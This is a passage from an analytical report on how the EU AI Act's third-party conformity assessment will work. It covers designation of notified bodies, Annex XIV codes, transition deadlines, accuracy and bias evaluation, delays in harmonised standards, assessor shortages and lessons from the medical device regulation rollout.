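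The Act requires neither kind of test. Both would give better evidence than a list of degrees, but only about the people who took part. If two of the three AI specialists at the Leipzig company left for better-paid jobs the following year, the result would be little evidence of the company's remaining expertise. Accreditation bodies and notifying authorities monitor notified bodies after designation, and in this field they probably need to check quite often whether the same people still work there.

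### The codes in Annex XIV

A designation covers only certain types of AI system. The amendment of July 2026 added Annex XIV to the Act, a list of codes that applicants and authorities must use to describe those types. Fourteen codes describe what the system is for, with eleven for the product laws in Section A and three for biometric systems. Another eight describe the technology. A notified body needs a code of each kind, for example the one for medical devices and the one for systems that process images.

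This gives 14 times 8, or 112, combinations. Suppose the Commission's list contained twenty notified bodies. Twelve of them work on medical devices, and eight of those twelve also cover in vitro diagnostics. Five work on ordinary products and three on biometrics. The grid shows how many of these invented bodies could assess each combination:

| | Symbolic AI | Structured data | Signals and audio | Text | Images and video | Learns from its environment | Generative AI | Other emerging AI |
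| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toys | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recreational boats | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lifts | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment for explosive atmospheres | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Radio equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pressure equipment | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cableways | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
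| Protective equipment | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gas appliances | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Medical devices | 0 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| In vitro diagnostics | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remote biometric identification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Biometric categorisation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Emotion recognition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

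In this example, the twenty notified bodies cover 21 combinations and leave 91 empty. The maker of a ride-on toy car that brakes when its camera sees an obstacle would find five bodies for toys, but none of them has the code for images. A company whose software recognises anger in callers' voices would find no body at all. A company whose software recognises emotions from faces would find only one, and would have no alternative if that body had a long backlog.

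Most of the 91 gaps would probably do no harm. Few companies are likely to build a gas boiler whose safety depends on an AI system reading text, and the July amendment probably removed most radio equipment from the high-risk group. A useful measure of capacity would therefore count the notified bodies for each combination that providers need. It should also include how many assessments each body can do, because a simple count gives a body with two AI specialists the same weight as one with thirty.

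Some systems are hard to place in the grid. The code for text covers machine learning but excludes generative AI and systems based on general-purpose models. A medical device that uses a large language model to read patients' notes therefore belongs under generative AI. If the same model can also order tests and adjust treatment on its own, it is an AI agent, and the annex puts agents under emerging technologies "not covered by other codes". But the code for generative AI seems to cover this system already. Until the authorities agree, a notified body that wants to assess agents should probably apply for both codes.

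The Commission can change the list by delegated act as technology develops. The Parliament and the Council have three months to object, or six if either asks for more time. After that, notified bodies would presumably still have to apply for any new code and show that they have the skills for it.

### The shortcuts for existing product bodies

Many organisations that will assess AI in products are already notified bodies under the product laws. The amendment makes it easier in several ways for them to get an AI designation.

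Where a product law provides for it, an organisation can submit a single application and go through a single examination for designation under both that law and the AI Act. The examples in the preamble are the two regulations on medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. The authority in charge of designations under the product law then also handles the AI part, unless the member state chooses another authority. This should help medical device bodies in countries that have not yet named an authority for the AI Act. An organisation that only wants to assess biometric systems cannot use this route, because no product law covers those systems.

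An organisation that works under several Section A laws needs to apply only once, and its AI designation then covers all of them. The Leipzig company, for example, does not have to apply separately for gloves and pressure vessels. The drawback is that a body that has shown it can assess AI in lifts could also assess AI in medical devices if it held a designation for both, although a wrong diagnosis is a very different failure from a lift door that closes too early. The technology codes only partly limit this risk, because they describe the type of AI and not the field in which it works.

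The authority may also reuse documents from earlier designations. If it has already checked a company's accounting, insurance and complaints procedure under another law, it can concentrate on the company's AI expertise.

The most far-reaching shortcut lets bodies that already assess products also assess the AI in those products before they have an AI designation. They can do this only if an authority has already checked, as part of their existing notification, that they meet the requirements in four paragraphs of Article 31, two on independence and two on competence.

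One of the paragraphs on competence requires knowledge of the relevant types of AI system. An authority that approved the Leipzig company for gloves in 2018 is unlikely to have asked about that. On a strict reading, the company may not assess AI in protective equipment until it gets a designation. On a more generous reading, the authority's check of similar general requirements under the product law is enough, but then a body with no AI specialists could start certifying AI systems.

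The strict reading fits the text better because the condition refers to the AI Act's own requirements. It would make the shortcut useless to most bodies outside the medical sector. Medical device bodies have assessed software containing AI for years, so their files are more likely to contain the necessary evidence. Any other body would be wise to ask its notifying authority for written confirmation before relying on this power.

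### What happens on 28 January 2028

Under Article 43(3), existing product bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. The article sets no end date for their temporary power, but recital 18, in the preamble, describes it as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, until late January 2028.

The difference matters for a body that applies in January 2028 and waits a year for a decision. Under the article's wording, it has met the deadline and can presumably continue its assessments in the meantime. If the recital is right, it has to stop assessing at the end of January until it gets the decision.

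The duties for AI in products start on 2 August 2028. If the recital were correct, the power would end six months before any manufacturer needed it, so it would help only those who wanted an early certificate. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this. A recital can help to interpret an unclear article but cannot add a condition that contradicts it, so a court would probably let the body continue. A manufacturer who plans to sell a device in August 2028 may still not want to rely on a court reaching that conclusion.

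The amendment has no rule for certificates that a body issued under the temporary power if the authority later rejects its application. It also does not specify what happens to a body that applies in February 2028. The recital confirms that organisations can apply at any time, even after the 18 months, but a late applicant probably loses the power to assess AI until it is designated.

A product body can avoid all these problems by applying early in 2027. But the temporary power gives it a reason to wait, because it can already do the work and may hope that other applicants will resolve the uncertainties first. If many bodies wait until the last weeks, the notifying authorities will receive most applications in the winter of 2027 and have about half a year to decide before the duties start.

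### How many authorities and assessors there are

According to a table kept by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organisation, nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority as of 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. Twelve had a draft law, an announcement or one of the two authorities, and six had designated neither.

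The nine states that had finished were Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Some have several notifying authorities for different sectors. Slovenia has five, and Finland and Ireland have four each, so the nine countries have at least 19 in total. Germany joined them in July, so at least ten member states had a notifying authority by the end of that month. Poland may have followed, since the lower house of its parliament had passed the necessary law in June.

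The number of authorities is a poor measure of how fast they can work. A Dutch draft law would give the task to ten sectoral authorities, each of which would need its own AI experts or have to borrow them from another. Hungary chose its national accreditation body as its notifying authority, so an applicant there can deal with one organisation throughout. This is probably faster, but no second organisation checks the accreditation body's judgement.

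Of the five most populous EU countries, only Italy was among the nine. France, Germany, Spain and Poland still had only draft laws in June. Many testing companies are in these countries, so the delay probably affects more potential assessors than a count of member states suggests. Notified bodies for medical devices have complained that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that have to designate them, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*.

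No bodies had been designated under the AI Act as of April 2026, according to a paper from that month. In May, Team-NB expected the first designations for medical devices in early 2027 at the earliest. The number in early December 2026 was therefore probably still zero, or close to it. No public figure shows how many organisations have applied, because the Commission lists only those that have completed the procedure.

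Some websites already name German companies as notified bodies for AI, possibly because of a misunderstanding about identification numbers. Under Article 35, quoted in DATUREX's *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies*, the Commission gives each notified body one number and uses it for every law. A company with a number for medical devices keeps the same number if it is later designated for AI, so the number alone does not prove that it may assess AI systems. A provider should check that the Commission's list includes the company under the AI Act, with the right codes.

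### Germany as an example

Germany had to have a notifying authority by 2 August 2025, according to the bill that its government sent to the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The cabinet did not adopt the bill until February 2026. According to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), the Bundestag passed it on 11 June and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, agreed on 10 July. The Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) came into force on 29 July, almost a year after the deadline.

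The law gives a central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that regulates telecommunications and energy networks. The agency already designates notified bodies for radio equipment. Before the law was passed, the Bundesnetzagentur's page *Notification* explained that the existing authorities for product laws would also take on designations under the AI Act, unless the new law provided otherwise. After the Bundesrat agreed to the law, the association of German testing companies welcomed the fact that established structures in individual sectors would stay in place.

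In the same statement, *KI-MIG*, the TÜV-Verband called for efficient designation procedures to be developed quickly. It wanted the federal government and the states to conclude their agreement on supervision straight after the summer break, and asked for enough staff and technology at the Bundesnetzagentur. The association's members are likely to be among the first applicants and would benefit from quick decisions. Still, the request was reasonable, because naming an authority in law does not give it staff who can examine an AI assessor.

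For gloves and pressure vessels, the Leipzig company would probably deal with the authority that already supervises it. For face recognition, the Future of Life Institute's table suggests it would apply to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would have to judge the company's AI skills without an earlier designation in the same field.

Suppose the company applied on 1 October 2026, two months after the law came into force, and the examination took twelve months. Without accreditation, it would have to wait another two months for possible objections and could start work on 1 December 2027, one day before providers of new biometric systems need a certificate. With accreditation, it could start in mid-October 2027 and would have about seven weeks for its first assessment. If it applied in December 2026 and the examination took just as long, it would miss the 2 December deadline with or without accreditation.

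## What one assessment takes in work, standards and people

Suppose the Leipzig company is designated for face recognition in autumn 2027, and its first client is the provider of the stadium system. The company has to follow the Act's own third-party procedure, set out in the European Commission's *Annex VII*.

### One file from application to certificate

The provider's application lists every AI system it develops under the same quality management system and includes technical documentation for each. The provider also declares in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another notified body, so during a shortage it cannot wait in line at two bodies at once.

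The audit of the quality management system covers the subjects in Article 17 of the Act, which include design controls, data governance, supplier management and the handling of serious incidents, according to the law firm CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*. The auditor judges whether the written procedures are adequate and whether people follow them. If a procedure requires developers to keep test photographs apart from training photographs, the auditor might ask for the records of a recent release. The July 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked companies meet some of these requirements in a simplified way. The Commission has to write guidelines specifying which requirements can be simplified, and auditors will need those guidelines to know what they may still demand.

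Providers formally need to submit a second application for the technical documentation, and they may choose a different notified body for it. Few are likely to do so, because the second body would have to learn about the company from scratch.

The documentation includes the provider's plan for monitoring the system after sale. Under the amendment, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for this plan. The duties for biometric systems begin three months later, so a provider that applies for assessment in good time may have to write its plan without the template.

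An assessor who is not satisfied with the documents can go further, but only in steps:

| What the assessor can use | When |
| --- | --- |
| Training, validation and test data | Where relevant, and only as far as the task requires |
| More evidence or tests from the provider | When a proper assessment needs them |
| The assessor's own tests | When the provider's tests are not satisfactory |
| The model itself, including its parameters | After all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and on a reasoned request |

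An assessor might suspect that the stadium system recognises some people partly by the background of their photographs. Before asking for the model's parameters, the assessor would have to test the system on edited photographs to see whether its output changes.

The notified body then gives the provider a reasoned decision. A certificate can carry conditions, such as limiting the system to cameras above a certain resolution. If the training data do not meet the Act's requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. Retraining is probably the most expensive outcome for a provider that has waited months for an assessor.

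After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically, may visit the provider's development and testing sites, and may test certified systems again. Certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years, so even a system that never changes needs its certificate renewed.

For the tumour software, the amended Article 43(3) also adds to the medical device procedure Annex VII's rules on access to data and models, further tests and retraining. It does not add the separate AI certificate, so the device certificate presumably covers both the device and AI parts of the assessment.

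### Accuracy and bias

Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, divide the judgement of what is appropriate into four choices: which measures to use, how to weigh them against each other, which data to test on, and where to set the pass mark. Each choice determines which errors matter most, so none is purely technical.

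One example is an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8 per cent accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well.

The stadium system has the same problem. Suppose 40,000 people come to a match and 20 of them are banned. The provider can set the system to raise an alarm easily or only when it is very sure:

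| Setting | Banned fans caught | Other visitors wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitive | 19 of 20 | 40 | 99.90% |
| Strict | 15 of 20 | 4 | 99.98% |
| Never raises an alarm | 0 of 20 | 0 | 99.95% |

A system that never raises an alarm has higher overall accuracy than the sensitive setting. The assessor therefore has to look at the two kinds of error separately and judge whether the provider's balance between them suits the system's purpose. Stopping 36 more innocent people to catch four more banned fans may be reasonable if the banned fans are violent, and unreasonable if they were banned for reselling tickets.

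Bias makes this harder because errors may fall mainly on one group. If a tenth of visitors belong to a group that the system wrongly flags five times as often as everyone else, about 14 of the 40 people stopped under the sensitive setting will come from that group. The Act requires the provider to document expected accuracy for the relevant groups but does not specify how large a difference between groups is acceptable.

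The assessor also has to check whether the provider tested each group enough to support its figures. Suppose the provider tested the system on 3,000 women with dark skin who were not on the list, and it wrongly flagged none of them. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 for this group, the provider would need about 30,000 tests without an error. Many providers will not have enough suitable photographs, and the assessor then has to decide whether to accept weaker evidence, ask for more data or restrict the certificate.

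For emotion recognition, it is unclear what counts as a correct answer. Developers usually train and test these systems on photographs that people have labelled "angry" or "sad". A high score then means that the system's answers match the labels, but the labellers may have been wrong about what the person in the photograph felt.

### Robustness and human oversight

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks the Act's requirements down into concrete checks and sorts them into controls, which examine procedures, documents and safeguards, and tests, which measure what a system does.

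Five of their seven checks for robustness are tests. They include stress tests with extreme loads or unusual cases, deliberate attacks, and faults introduced on purpose to see whether the system recovers. For the stadium system, an assessor could measure how error rates change in rain, under floodlights or when people wear scarves over their chins. Nobody can test every combination of weather, camera and clothing, so it is hard to know when to stop.

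All seven checks for human oversight are checks of controls. For example, an assessor confirms that an operator can override the system and that the system logs its decisions. These checks are quick, but an assessor learns little from them about what operators will do when they are busy.

For remote identification of this kind, Article 14 requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. At the sensitive setting in the table, about two thirds of the alarms would be false. Two tired stewards might start waving everyone through, or trust the screen and stop everyone it flags. To find out, the assessor would have to watch stewards use the system, ideally with some false alarms planted among the real ones. The Act allows further tests where a proper assessment needs them, but such a trial takes far longer than reading a manual.

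### Deciding without a threshold

The missing standards explain only part of this difficulty. The planned standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is meant to describe how to select, measure and validate accuracy metrics, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues do not expect it to settle which errors are acceptable. They argue that standards bodies tend to avoid such questions and that researchers do not agree on acceptable error rates across such different uses.

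Toy standards contain numbers based on a judgement about how much risk to children is acceptable, so standards bodies can make such judgements in a narrow field. Similar numbers may eventually appear for a single use of AI, such as face recognition at entrances. But a standard that covers tumour detection, exam scoring and crowd surveillance can hardly set one pass mark for all three.

Without a pass mark, the assessor starts from the provider's reasoning. The provider has to name its measures and explain why they suit the system. The assessor can then ask whether the system's errors are tolerable given its purpose and the harm each error could do, and whether other available systems make fewer errors. The comparison with other systems matters because the Act's preamble ties accuracy to the generally acknowledged state of the art.

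Face recognition is a fairly easy case for such comparisons, because the American standards agency NIST tests many algorithms on the same photographs and publishes their error rates. An assessor of software that recognises anger in voices would probably find nothing comparable. The Act tells the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found it uncertain whether any were being developed.

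Checklists also leave assessors to decide what is good enough. For example, Buscemi and colleagues propose checking whether a model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, but the check sets no threshold for alignment. Two competent notified bodies could therefore examine the same file and reach different decisions, each with sound reasons. Each would also need time to write down its reasons, which a numerical limit would make unnecessary.

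### A trial on an art installation

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports the most detailed trial, an Austrian assessment of the emotion recognition software in RIOT. RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expressions. Because the standards are still missing, a notified body would have to assess this kind of software under the AI Act.

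The researchers used the AI assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. It is a long questionnaire for assessors that covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

They had tried to certify the original software in earlier work and found several failings. Nobody maintained it any more, so they could only record the failings. For the new trial they rebuilt the model, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again.

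The model failed the first assessment on fairness because the data contained too little information about race, age and other characteristics to show how well it worked for different people. The researchers added labels for these characteristics and changed the training and test data. Technical testing then revealed further weaknesses in the documentation, test procedures and consistency of the model's performance. The improved model was more accurate and met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness.

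The trial covered only these two of the six dimensions. The researchers rated others as carrying a similar risk but left them out for lack of time. Their model was very small by current standards, and they had all its code and data. An assessor of a commercial product would face a larger system and a company with trade secrets to protect.

The researchers built, repaired and judged the model themselves, so the trial does not show how an independent assessor would have decided. But it gives some support to the Act's rule that assessors may demand or carry out tests, because they found problems in testing that a document review could have missed.

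Buscemi and colleagues applied their checks to an AI system from the automotive sector. Cars fall under Section B, so Annex VII does not apply to them, but the trial shows that the same checks can be used outside the laboratory. Neither trial was a full third-party assessment, in which an outside body would also audit the company and take responsibility for its decision.

### Time and money

There are no actual fees or durations to report for the Annex VII procedure, because probably no bodies had been designated by early December 2026. The best-known official figure is the Commission's forecast, in its 2021 impact assessment, that verifying a high-risk system would cost between €3,000 and €7,500.

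This looks too low for a first biometric assessment. At an assumed rate of €1,500 a day, it would pay for two to five days of work. An assessor might read the documentation in that time, but would hardly have time to audit the company, examine its data and run tests as well.

The assessor's own tests could easily become the largest part of an assessment. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes two obstacles to such testing for medical devices. Before a notified body can see a manufacturer's patient data, both sides need secure systems and data protection agreements, which the association thinks may be too demanding in practice. The notified body also needs good data of its own, independent of the manufacturer's, and such data are scarce.

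Biometric assessors have the same problem. If the Leipzig company tests the stadium system on the provider's photographs, it will not notice that the provider chose easy ones. If it downloads photographs from the internet, the system may have been trained on them. The company would do best to collect new photographs from volunteers. This takes months, but the company can reuse the photographs as long as no provider gets hold of them.

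Surveillance also takes time from new applications. Suppose a small team has 200 working days a year, a first assessment takes 40 of them, and each certified system needs five days of surveillance a year. The team can complete five assessments in its first year. In the second year, surveillance takes 25 days and leaves time for four new assessments. In the third, it takes 45 days and leaves time for three. These numbers are invented, but the decline would occur with any realistic ones unless the team grows or works faster, perhaps with AI tools that help it read the files.

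### The standards in late 2026

The standards come from JTC 21, the joint committee on AI of CEN and CENELEC. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Stage in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Published, and cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Public enquiry began in May, publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In development |
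| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | In development |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data sets | In development |
| prEN 18285 | How to carry out a conformity assessment | In development |

For the first part of their work, assessors can now compare the stadium provider's procedures with the finished standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life, intended mainly for demonstrating compliance with Article 17. Assessors still have no agreed text for examining the AI system itself.

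The draft standard prEN 18285 is meant for assessors. According to the German engineering association VDE, it will describe the phases of an assessment, the types of evidence for each requirement, and the roles of the provider and the notified body. It could make notified bodies more consistent in what they ask for, even where they still have to decide what is sufficient. In a preparatory technical report, JTC 21 looked for gaps in existing certification schemes and considered how ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, could apply to high-risk AI. The report's catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence*, lists data quality and measurement among the technical challenges.

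The last steps for one standard, EN 18286, took just under a year, from the start of the public enquiry to citation in the Official Journal. The enquiry, in which national standards bodies vote and comment on a draft, ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

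According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months late, and should be published on 12 January 2027. If citation takes another three months, as it did for EN 18286, the standard will be cited in April 2027.

A draft standard that moves at the same speed as EN 18286 would have to enter enquiry by about 18 December 2026 to be cited by 2 December 2027. To meet the August 2028 deadline for products, it would have to enter enquiry by mid-August 2027. These estimates are based on only one standard, and later ones could go faster. But a biometric provider that wants to use internal control needs standards for all the requirements, so it has to wait for the slowest one and then needs time to apply them. Common specifications from the Commission could fill a gap sooner. Without them, most biometric providers should probably not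 count on using internal control by December 2027.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, so the committee began work on requirements that lawmakers were still negotiating. The Commission revised its request in June 2025. The standards are also difficult to write because they have to suit very different systems and the science behind many of the measurements is unsettled.

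A shortage of experts seems to have contributed as well, judging by two steps reported in the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). In September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI standards projects that the Commission had not requested, until the requested ones had passed their enquiries. In October it asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of experts who were already active.

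The board also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if its enquiry was positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee then deals with the comments only in the next version, which it starts as soon as the first is published. This saves months, but assessors may have to learn a second version soon after the first, and providers may have to revise files they have just finished.

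CEN and CENELEC argue that the enquiry keeps the process open to everyone, but with smaller drafting groups, fewer people shape the text before it. In late November 2026 the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

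Team-NB expects the delay in standards to add costs for manufacturers and notified bodies. It does not regard the missing standards as an insurmountable problem, because assessors can refer to the state of the art instead.

### What a management system certificate proves

Many companies already advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A company obtains one by showing an auditor that it assigns responsibilities, assesses the risks of its AI and corrects its mistakes. Autischer and colleagues point out that the certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act, because the standard concerns the organisation and contains no technical specification for a particular AI system.

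The stadium provider could have an excellent management system and a poor product. Its staff might test the system carefully, find that it often misidentifies older women, record this as a known weakness and plan to fix it next year. That could satisfy an auditor of the management system, but a notified body would have to decide whether the system may be sold before the fix.

The same limit applies in part to EN 18286. This standard is closer to the Act than ISO/IEC 42001 because, as Adam Leon Smith explains, it uses "quality" to mean compliance with the whole Act. A company that follows it should therefore be less likely to build a system that breaks the rules. Annex VII still requires a separate examination of each system, and dropping this examination would make little sense while nobody knows how reliably good procedures lead to good AI systems.

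A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 can still save time. Much of the paperwork overlaps, and an auditor who finds orderly records will finish sooner.

### Who can do the work

Assessing the stadium system requires expertise in company auditing, machine learning and statistics, biometrics, cybersecurity, and fundamental rights such as privacy and non-discrimination. One person may cover two of these five fields but is very unlikely to cover them all, so a notified body with a single AI specialist can do little of the work.

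Notified bodies for medical devices have the best starting point. Their association, Team-NB, wrote in April 2025 that its members had assessed AI in devices for years and that it expected them to expand smoothly to AI Act work. It saw the main obstacles as administrative and legal. Team-NB has an interest in presenting its members as ready, but the claim is plausible for the kinds of image analysis software they already know. They have less experience with fundamental rights, because device law concentrates on safety and health.

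Auditors of AI management systems are another source of assessors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. Commercial courses for lead auditors typically last about a week. That may be enough for an experienced auditor to learn the standard and soon help with the first half of an Annex VII assessment, but it is far too short to teach anyone how to check whether a face recognition model was tested on its own training data.

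For the second half, notified bodies need people who have built or tested such models. They can hire data scientists and teach them to audit, or hire auditors and teach them data science. Training data scientists is probably faster, because they can learn the procedures by accompanying an experienced colleague on several assessments. But a new field has few assessments to accompany, and AI companies want the same data scientists and can usually pay them more.

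Britain has the best figures on the wider market. A 2024 study for the British government counted about 524 firms offering AI assurance, meaning services and tools for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. These firms employed an estimated 12,572 people in this work, but only 84 of the firms specialised in it.

Most of these people are not assessors in the sense of the AI Act. The count includes consultants who help companies prepare for audits and developers who sell testing software. It also covers a country outside the EU, whose firms would need a legal entity in a member state to become notified bodies. The government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance lists the lack of skilled people among the market's main problems and proposes a framework that describes the skills assessors need. Because those skills are still being defined, nobody can yet reliably count the people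 who have them.

### Competition from the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of hardware and software, applies in full from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for biometric systems begin. Most manufacturers will be able to assess their own products, but firewalls and some other sensitive products need an outside assessor. Manufacturers of certain other products, including password managers and operating systems, may assess them without an outside assessor only if they follow harmonised standards or certain substitutes.

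Late standards therefore increase the demand for assessors under the Cyber Resilience Act too. The first standard was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Manufacturers and notified bodies have little more than a year to work with it, and will have less time with later standards.

Article 35 of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Notification of conformity assessment bodies*, requires member states to "strive to ensure" that the EU has enough notified bodies by 11 December 2026, to avoid bottlenecks. The article does not specify how many would be enough, and a duty to strive is hard to enforce. The AI Act has no equivalent date.

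Assessments under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act compete mainly for people who can attack a system and judge its defences. A testing company with three such people will probably put Cyber Resilience Act work first, because that law covers far more products and relies on methods that security laboratories have practised for years. Biometric AI offers fewer clients, and the company will lose some of them once the AI standards are complete.

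The overlap between the laws also saves some work. Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, so one examination of the stadium system's defences could cover both laws. Accuracy, bias and human oversight still need different specialists. Medical devices are outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the maker of the tumour software saves no work this way, but may still have to wait for a security expert who is busy assessing firewalls.

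Public authorities are recruiting too. The amendment calls for the AI Office to receive enough permanent staff with in-depth technical expertise, and national authorities and accreditation bodies need similar expertise to supervise the assessors. A specialist who moves from a notified body to one of these offices may improve supervision, but leaves the notified body with one fewer person to process applications.

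## What happened when medical device rules outran their assessors

In 2017 the EU replaced its medical device laws with two stricter regulations, partly because of a breast implant fraud. Regulation 2017/745 (the MDR) covers devices from plasters to pacemakers, and Regulation 2017/746 (the IVDR) covers in vitro diagnostics such as HIV tests. Both gave notified bodies much more work and required each to qualify again before doing any of it.

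Too few notified bodies were ready in time, and the EU has repeatedly postponed the deadlines. The Commission has collected figures from these bodies since early 2021, so the shortage is unusually well documented.

### More work and no authorised assessors

A manufacturer that had held a certificate for a heart catheter for fifteen years under the old laws had to apply for a new one under the MDR, often with more clinical evidence, even if the catheter had not changed.

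Other manufacturers needed a notified body for the first time. For example, the MDR moved much diagnostic software out of the lowest class. The increase was largest for in vitro diagnostics. The Commission estimated that about 8 per cent of these had needed a notified body before the IVDR, and that about 80 per cent would need one under it.

Around 80 notified bodies worked under the old laws in the early 2010s. After the breast implant fraud, authorities inspected them more strictly, and some gave up or lost their authorisation. Fewer than 60 were left by 2017, and each needed a new designation before it could issue certificates under the new regulations.

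Assessors could apply for designation under the new medical device rules from 26 November 2017. The national authority checked the application and wrote a preliminary report. The Commission then assembled a joint assessment team, normally one of its own experts and two from other member states. The team had up to 90 days to review the documents, and then visited the applicant with the national authority. The applicant had to correct any problems they found, and the authority and the team had to review the corrections. A committee of national authorities made a recommendation, and after the formal notification the other member states had 28 days to object.

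Joint assessments make it harder for a weak applicant to be designated by choosing a lenient country, but they also required a small pool of experts to visit dozens of applicants. The first designation under the MDR went to the British body BSI in January 2019, 14 months after applications opened. Many other applicants waited about two years or longer. The pandemic then interrupted site visits, and Brexit ended British bodies' EU designations at the end of 2020.

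The MDR was supposed to apply from May 2020. The EU postponed it by a year because of the pandemic, but even in 2021 there were fewer than half as many designated bodies as there had been under the old laws.

### What the surveys found

The numbers of bodies in the table come from an industry survey, Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), and are for the nearest year-end. The other figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the Commission funded. The study includes the Commission's own earlier surveys, and in most rounds every notified body answered. Applications and certificates are running totals under the MDR.

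| Survey | Bodies for devices | Bodies for diagnostics | Device applications | Device certificates | Bodies for which at most half of device files arrived complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 18 | 4 | 1,840 | 224 | No figure |
| September 2021 | 25 | 6 | 3,920 | 502 | No figure |
| October 2022 | 36 | 7 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 22 of 32 |
| October 2023 | 42 | 12 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 29 of 39 |
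| October 2024 | 50 | 13 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 of 50 |
| October 2025 | 52 | 19 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 37 of 51 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 19 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 38 of 52 |

There were 53 bodies in total in February 2026, counting once the eighteen that work on both devices and diagnostics. The total had risen by only two in the previous sixteen months and was probably still close to 53 in late 2026.

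More than half of the notified bodies for medical devices were designated after the end of 2021, when the MDR had already applied for seven months. A new designation adds little capacity at first. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 bodies had not yet issued a certificate covering both a company's quality management system and a product.

The work is also unevenly spread. Of the 41 bodies that answered Team-NB's survey, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each under the new regulations, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. The median was 68. Losing one of the two largest bodies would remove far more capacity than several new ones would add.

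Notified bodies issued about 3,600 device certificates in the year to October 2023, 4,900 in the following year and 7,000 in the year after that. Output nearly doubled in two years while the number of bodies grew by about a quarter, so the existing bodies must have increased their output, either by hiring or by working faster. The small rise between October 2025 and February 2026 is misleading because one body changed how it counts.

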